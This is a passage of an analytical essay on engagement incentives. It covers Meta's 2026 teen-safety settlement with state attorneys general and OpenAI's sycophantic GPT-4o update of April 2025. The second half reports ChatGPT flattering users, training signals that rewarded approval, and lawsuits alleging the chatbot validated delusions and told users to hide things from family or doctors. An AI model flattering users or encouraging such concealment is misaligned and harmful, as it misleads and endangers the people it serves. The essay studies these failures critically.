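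- **Feed.** The option of a chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows. Meta must offer it every 90 days, without favouring either answer, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. Parents can require it.
- **Likes.** Hidden by default, on the teenager's own posts and everyone else's.

The judgment also bans filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup. Zuckerberg had lifted an earlier, temporary ban on cosmetic filters because he found the evidence of harm anecdotal. He let people make the filters, but Instagram would not recommend them. Meta says it blocked teenagers from using surgery filters before the settlement.

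None of these terms changes what Instagram's recommender rewards. A teenager who changes no settings will still get the ranked feed for up to two hours a day. Bejar objected to the Associated Press, in a story PBS carried as *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, that two hours of cigarettes a day would be just as bad for you because of what they deliver. He wants Meta to deal with what it recommends to teenagers. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that the settlement also leaves infinite scrolling in place. In July, the European Commission had named infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations in its preliminary finding that Meta's apps are addictive by design.

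The cigarette comparison is unfair if much of the harm comes from lost sleep and homework time, since spending fewer hours on Instagram would directly help with both. But the two-hour limit is more than two and a half times the 46 minutes a day that Meta projected for its average Instagram user, so it won't change most teenagers' use unless they use Instagram far more than other people do. The limit is aimed at the heaviest users, who are probably the most likely to be harmed. The night block should affect more teenagers, since they can be awake at one in the morning without having reached the two-hour limit.

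A time limit is also a proxy, and Meta can comply with it without serving teenagers any better. The exemption for long videos gives the company a reason to move them from short clips to 25-minute ones. But the agreement bars Meta from padding videos to reach the threshold, suggesting long ones when teenagers run out of time, or letting them start again with a second account.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance each year for five years. Meta and a committee of attorneys general will choose the auditor together, and Meta will pay. The auditor can see internal data and communications, and if the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The full reports will be confidential, which disappointed Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit organisation, but the auditor must publish a summary of each one. The auditor will check whether Meta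 has kept its promises, but Bejar wants Meta to have to show that teenagers suffer less harm, as measured by someone else. Meta also announced an independent research foundation with access to data from users who consent, but PPC Land found no mention of it in the agreement or the judgment.

### What Meta will pay

Reports of the total range from $16.7 billion to about $18 billion. The exhibits to the settlement give these amounts:

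| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed yearly instalments | $11.66 billion |
| States' legal costs | $0.08 billion |
| Separate claims over the sharing of Facebook users' data | $0.46 billion |
| **Guaranteed total** | **$12.19 billion** |
| Ten further instalments, if rivals adopt similar limits | $5.02 billion |
| **Maximum** | **$17.21 billion** |

The guaranteed figures don't add up exactly because of rounding. The lowest published total leaves out the legal costs and the data claims. Meta (2026) gave the figure of about $18 billion and counted Texas among the participating states. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the separate Texas settlement was worth more than $1 billion, which accounts for most of the difference.

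Rossini calculates that $17 billion over ten years is about 1% of the revenue Meta can expect in that time. The payment is much larger relative to the revenue from teenagers. At the second quarter's rate, Meta earns some $237 billion a year from advertising, so teenagers would bring in about $4.7 billion on Lyons's figure and less than $2.4 billion on Zuckerberg's. Each guaranteed instalment is about $1.17 billion, which is a quarter of a year's revenue from teenagers if Lyons was right and at least half if Zuckerberg was. Meta might have chosen a different goal in 2016 if it had known about this bill.

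Meta's shares edged up after the settlement was announced, according to Axios' *Meta agrees to $17 billion deal*, even though the company said it would record an expense of about $10 billion for the third quarter. Shareholders had feared a much larger penalty, so their relief could have hidden some concern about the new limits. Still, this small rise and the fall on the opening day of the trial both seem to reflect the size of the legal bill, and neither is a sign that investors had begun to worry about losing teenagers or their parents as customers.

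### Why no platform wants to go first

About 30% of the yearly instalments depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap, which the settlement calls "Core Industry Members". Meta owes this further $5.02 billion only if all three accept equivalent restrictions on teenagers' time, and if any of them with annual profits above $10 billion must also pay the states a matching amount. The companies can accept the restrictions by signing an agreement, becoming subject to a law, or adopting them voluntarily and having an auditor confirm it. A state that never meets the conditions loses its share, which Meta keeps.

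The restrictions also depend on whether rivals adopt them. If all three companies do, Meta's time limit tightens to one hour per app, the night block lengthens to 10pm–7am, and both last ten years. If they don't, Meta can drop both after five years.

On the day of the settlement, Meta wrote of the new protections that "we cannot do it alone" in its *Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube to Join Us in Supporting Teens* (2026). The company's statement added that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". That is probably true, given what Judge Boasberg found about switching between apps.

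If it is true, it also explains how Lyons could be right that safety is good for business while no company provides enough of it. Suppose two apps each earn $100 million a year from teenagers. An app that introduces a strict time limit loses $10 million because teenagers scroll less, but gains $15 million over time because parents trust it and its users stay longer. If its rival has no limit, though, another $20 million of business moves to the rival. With these invented figures, the first app earns:

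| | Rival has no limit | Rival has the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| First app has no limit | $100 million | $120 million |
| First app has a limit | $85 million | $105 million |

Both apps earn more if both have limits than if neither does ($105 million against $100 million). But whatever the rival does, the first app earns $15 million more without a limit. The rival faces the same choice, so neither sets a limit. This is much like the trap in Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms.

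Companies could agree on limits among themselves, but rivals that jointly restrict what they offer customers risk an antitrust suit. A legislature can impose limits on all of them at once, as Australia did when it barred under-16s from social media. The US Congress hasn't passed such a law, and Rossini argues that state attorneys general have filled the gap with consumer protection suits.

There are reasons to be wary of Meta's account. It had just agreed to costly restrictions and would naturally like its competitors to bear them too. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* also identifies this motive. Meta's appeal to TikTok and YouTube is also hard to reconcile with its defence in Tennessee. If teenagers' extra minutes were worth as little as Lyons said, Meta would lose little by letting TikTok have them. Meta could fairly answer that it was worried about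 the teenagers, who would be no better off spending the same hours on another app, but that wouldn't explain why the states should get $5 billion less if TikTok and YouTube refuse to pay.

The claim that no platform will act alone is also too strong as a general rule, since Meta introduced Teen Accounts without waiting for anyone. But before the trials, it hadn't imposed a daily limit that teenagers couldn't switch off by themselves. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who now campaigns for children's safety online, told Bansal and Hendrix that the industry had long asked people to trust companies to develop safety measures on their own. She agreed with Meta that voluntary action by one company isn't enough, but wondered why it had taken a court case to get Meta to admit it.

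### What had changed by December 2026

The settlement required very little to change on teenagers' screens by early December. The first payments were due by September 26, and Meta and the states had until late October to choose an auditor. The chronological feed option and the pauses are due in late December. Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce the time limit and the night block, and until August 2027 to deploy its new system for estimating users' ages. The auditor's first public summary is unlikely to appear before late 2027. So nobody can yet say whether the settlement will reduce teenagers' time on Instagram or make them any better off.

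TikTok and YouTube did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked them about Meta's appeal in August. TikTok settled with Alabama about a month later. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, writes that TikTok made product concessions that look similar to Meta's, sometimes in the same words. The company will pay Alabama $116.2 million up front, and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it.

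Keller calls Meta's conditional payment a "bounty" for imposing rules on its competitors and has found no precedent for it. TikTok's version rewards Alabama for helping to bring other states into a deal with TikTok. Both arrangements give officials a financial reason to spread terms that a company negotiated for itself, which may not be the best terms for teenagers. If a state gives TikTok, YouTube or Snap easier terms on time limits or age checks than Meta accepted, it must loosen Meta's terms too. If Meta agrees to stricter time limits in another state before August 2028, it must apply them in all the states that settled.

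Even in Alabama, the further restrictions on Meta can't take effect until YouTube and Snap are under equivalent obligations. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, has called Meta's settlement weaker than what his own state won. The settlement's two-hour daily limit is stricter than New Mexico's limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, but a parent can lift the two-hour limit. The settlement covers only the states' claims, so thousands of claims by families and school districts remain.

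## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

ChatGPT writes answers rather than ranking a feed, but its maker, OpenAI, can still tune those answers on what users click and choose between versions by how often people come back. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT lavish praise on its users. It began withdrawing the update three days later, without a court order or an advertiser boycott. This looks like the fastest self-correction of any case so far.

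Researchers call the fault sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or praise them whether or not they deserve it. Like clickbait, it can please people in the moment and serve them badly, but it may never disappoint them the way clickbait does.

### How the flattery got in

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out on April 29 and attributed the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed three days later and explained the mechanism.

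GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. To train such a model, OpenAI has it write several responses to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. People decide how much each signal counts, as they do with the weights in a Facebook feed.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Suppose a user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal, and the model produces one candid answer and one flattering one. With invented scores, the result depends on the weight of the new signal:

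| Answer | Other signals | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once thumbs ratings count for more than a third of the total. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and it did not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

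### What the tests missed

OpenAI's automated evaluations and A/B tests of the update looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that the company tried several candidate versions on some of its users. Four employees said users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

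The A/B tests could hardly have caught the fault. OpenAI says these tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training has made a model better at getting thumbs-ups, a test that counts thumbs-ups will show an improvement. Facebook made a similar mistake when it judged fixes to its "meaningful social interactions" score by their effect on that score.

Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before release reported that this one "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going, and staff set up a channel to discuss the problem. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI relied on its metrics over its testers' impressions and released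 the update.

Only part of this was an engagement objective. The thumbs signal used in training is recorded activity, like a Facebook "like", but it rewarded approval of an answer rather than longer conversations or next-day visits. OpenAI considered daily return later, when it chose among finished candidates. Neither OpenAI nor the employees who spoke to the Times said the company had trained GPT-4o directly on time spent or return visits. The main reward signal, the safety checks and the staff's impressions were not engagement measures at all.

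Still, choosing between model versions by how often users return can have much the same effect as training on return visits, and flattery can bring users back.

### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24. Vocal users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one asked about a soggy cereal café as a joke, it replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

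The public hated a model that testers had liked, perhaps partly because the two groups were different people. The complaints came from users who post about ChatGPT, while the A/B tests measured ordinary users, most of whom never post anything. People may also enjoy a compliment but grow suspicious when they see the same one in everyone else's screenshots. Either way, the backlash doesn't show that the average user disliked the update.

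The withdrawal also removed less flattery than it seemed to, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding over the previous version.

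### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated people less and pushed back more against delusions. Some users protested that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, then announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on February 13, which drew more protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people.

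These protesters wanted the opposite of what users had demanded in April. As with Instagram's full-screen feed in 2022, the volume of complaints alone doesn't explain the company's response. By February, OpenAI could ignore the people who loved GPT-4o because there were so few of them, at least counting only those who still used it.

OpenAI had taken its users' preferences more seriously in October. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and declared a "Code Orange". He wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can meet such a goal without flattery, by giving better answers. But OpenAI had made its product safer, concluded that this was hurting it commercially, and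 responded by letting customers choose a friendlier personality. The company noticed a threat to its business and acted on it, as the argument for self-correction predicts, but the commercial pressure was to undo part of a safety improvement.

### Do people prefer flattery, and do they return to it?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 of them discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. People rated the flattering chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also became more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

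The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, though, because the researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rather go back to a flattering chatbot than to one that condemns their actions.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral option in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to value its objectivity. So a company that offered only a flattering chatbot would please a majority but disappoint a large minority.

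In another of their studies, 1,364 people either used one of these chatbots every other day for three weeks or used none. Those who used the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The effect is small, but users who notice it are likely to blame their friends rather than the chatbot.

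The appeal of flattery may wear off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied warmth, which is related to flattery but not the same. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less inclined to befriend people, and had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

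Attachment grew over the same month that enjoyment fell, which is a problem for the market argument because it depends on people leaving products they enjoy less. People became sadder when conversations ended, especially with the friendly versions, and those who had used the friendly versions reported more interest in AI companionship afterwards. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The friendly versions brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. A company that tracked only return visits could mistake this attachment for satisfaction.

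Kirk and colleagues also found that people liked moderate warmth best and disliked the most extreme version. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly cooler than the most popular setting, so a company guided by ratings would have had reason to make its models warmer. If flattery works the same way, users would punish an update as flattering as HH and tolerate one like GG, which is roughly what happened.

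None of these trials measured whether people return by choice, because the researchers scheduled the conversations. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) analyzed a three-week trial and found that people given a flattering chatbot used it more and more for subjective personal questions, but the trend didn't differ significantly from those for balanced and challenging chatbots. The most direct evidence on whether people choose to return is therefore OpenAI's unpublished test of HH, which the Times learned about from employees.

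Thumbs ratings can also miss harms that users don't notice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated. Users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or taking decisions out of their hands. Ratings were below average when people seemed to have acted on the chatbot's advice or moral verdicts, often with regret, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users can't report a false belief they haven't recognized, so their feedback gives the company no commercial reason to correct the problem.

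The Claude data come only from people who chose to give a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The paper also shows that a company doesn't have to pass its users' bias on to its model. On 360 artificial prompts, a standard system for scoring Claude's answers during training did little to encourage or discourage the risky responses.

### Harm and lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, which sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August, and by November OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits.

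These cases can't show how much harm flattery caused. Some of the people were already unwell, and Raine began these conversations in March, before the update. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week's conversations, but some would have had them without ChatGPT. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely people may use it more. Whatever the cause, a metric based on frequent use would give its highest scores to the users who were doing worst.

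More suits followed in 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, but they also cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to raise engagement. Florida had sued in June. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (IBTimes UK, 2026) covers a suit by Bowen Wan's parents, who allege that before she died, GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her epilepsy medication and told her to hide it from her doctors. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan to murder him. If that is true, the danger was to someone other than the user, and no retention figure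 would have reflected it.

After withdrawing the update in April, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. On August 4, 2025, before Raine's parents sued, it introduced reminders to take breaks. Later it began searching conversations for signs of self-harm and alerting parents. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

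AI models continued to flatter users. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5 and a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Those tests are more than a year old, so they don't measure how much ChatGPT flatters people in December 2026.

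### Who pays for ChatGPT

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what [they] came for". It added that it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return rate is a better objective than time spent, but it is still a proxy for usefulness, and HH did well on it.

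Subscriptions give OpenAI some reason to mean what it wrote. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model, so someone who asks ten questions a month brings in as much money as someone who asks a thousand, and costs less to serve. But OpenAI still gains if people feel too attached to cancel.

Advertising could weaken that restraint. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *챗GPT, 200일 만에 연간 환산 광고매출 10억달러 돌파*, put this at 2.5% of the company's total revenue. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so the ads bring in less than a dollar per user per year. OpenAI therefore has far less to lose from shorter conversations than Meta has from shorter visits.

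According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and don't appear in emotionally vulnerable conversations. If so, OpenAI earns no ad revenue from a conversation in which a distressed user confides in ChatGPT, though it may earn some if she returns the next day to ask which mattress to buy. Keeping ads out of vulnerable conversations protects advertisers, as YouTube's demonetisation does, but it doesn't change what ChatGPT tells the user.

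### Why OpenAI withdrew the update

Market discipline in the strict sense is the least likely explanation for the rollback. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions lost users or revenue, and three days would have been too short to detect people leaving for good. OpenAI's commercial evidence came from A/B tests as short as those that mislead other platforms, and it favoured keeping the update. OpenAI may have acted early because it expected to lose users if the ridicule continued, which is plausible for a company with strong rivals. In that case, it was responding to a forecast based on bad publicity rather than to actual losses.

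Professional judgement mattered too. Staff had identified the problem before release, and OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so nobody had to argue over whether it was a fault. The company also had the previous version ready to restore. But it had overruled the same staff's objection a few days earlier, and the difference by Sunday was that users were mocking ChatGPT in public.

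OpenAI therefore probably withdrew the update to protect its reputation, and it used professional judgement to decide what to fix. GG is the best evidence for this. Altman publicly criticised its flattery, but it drew far less ridicule than HH, and OpenAI kept it as the default after the withdrawal.
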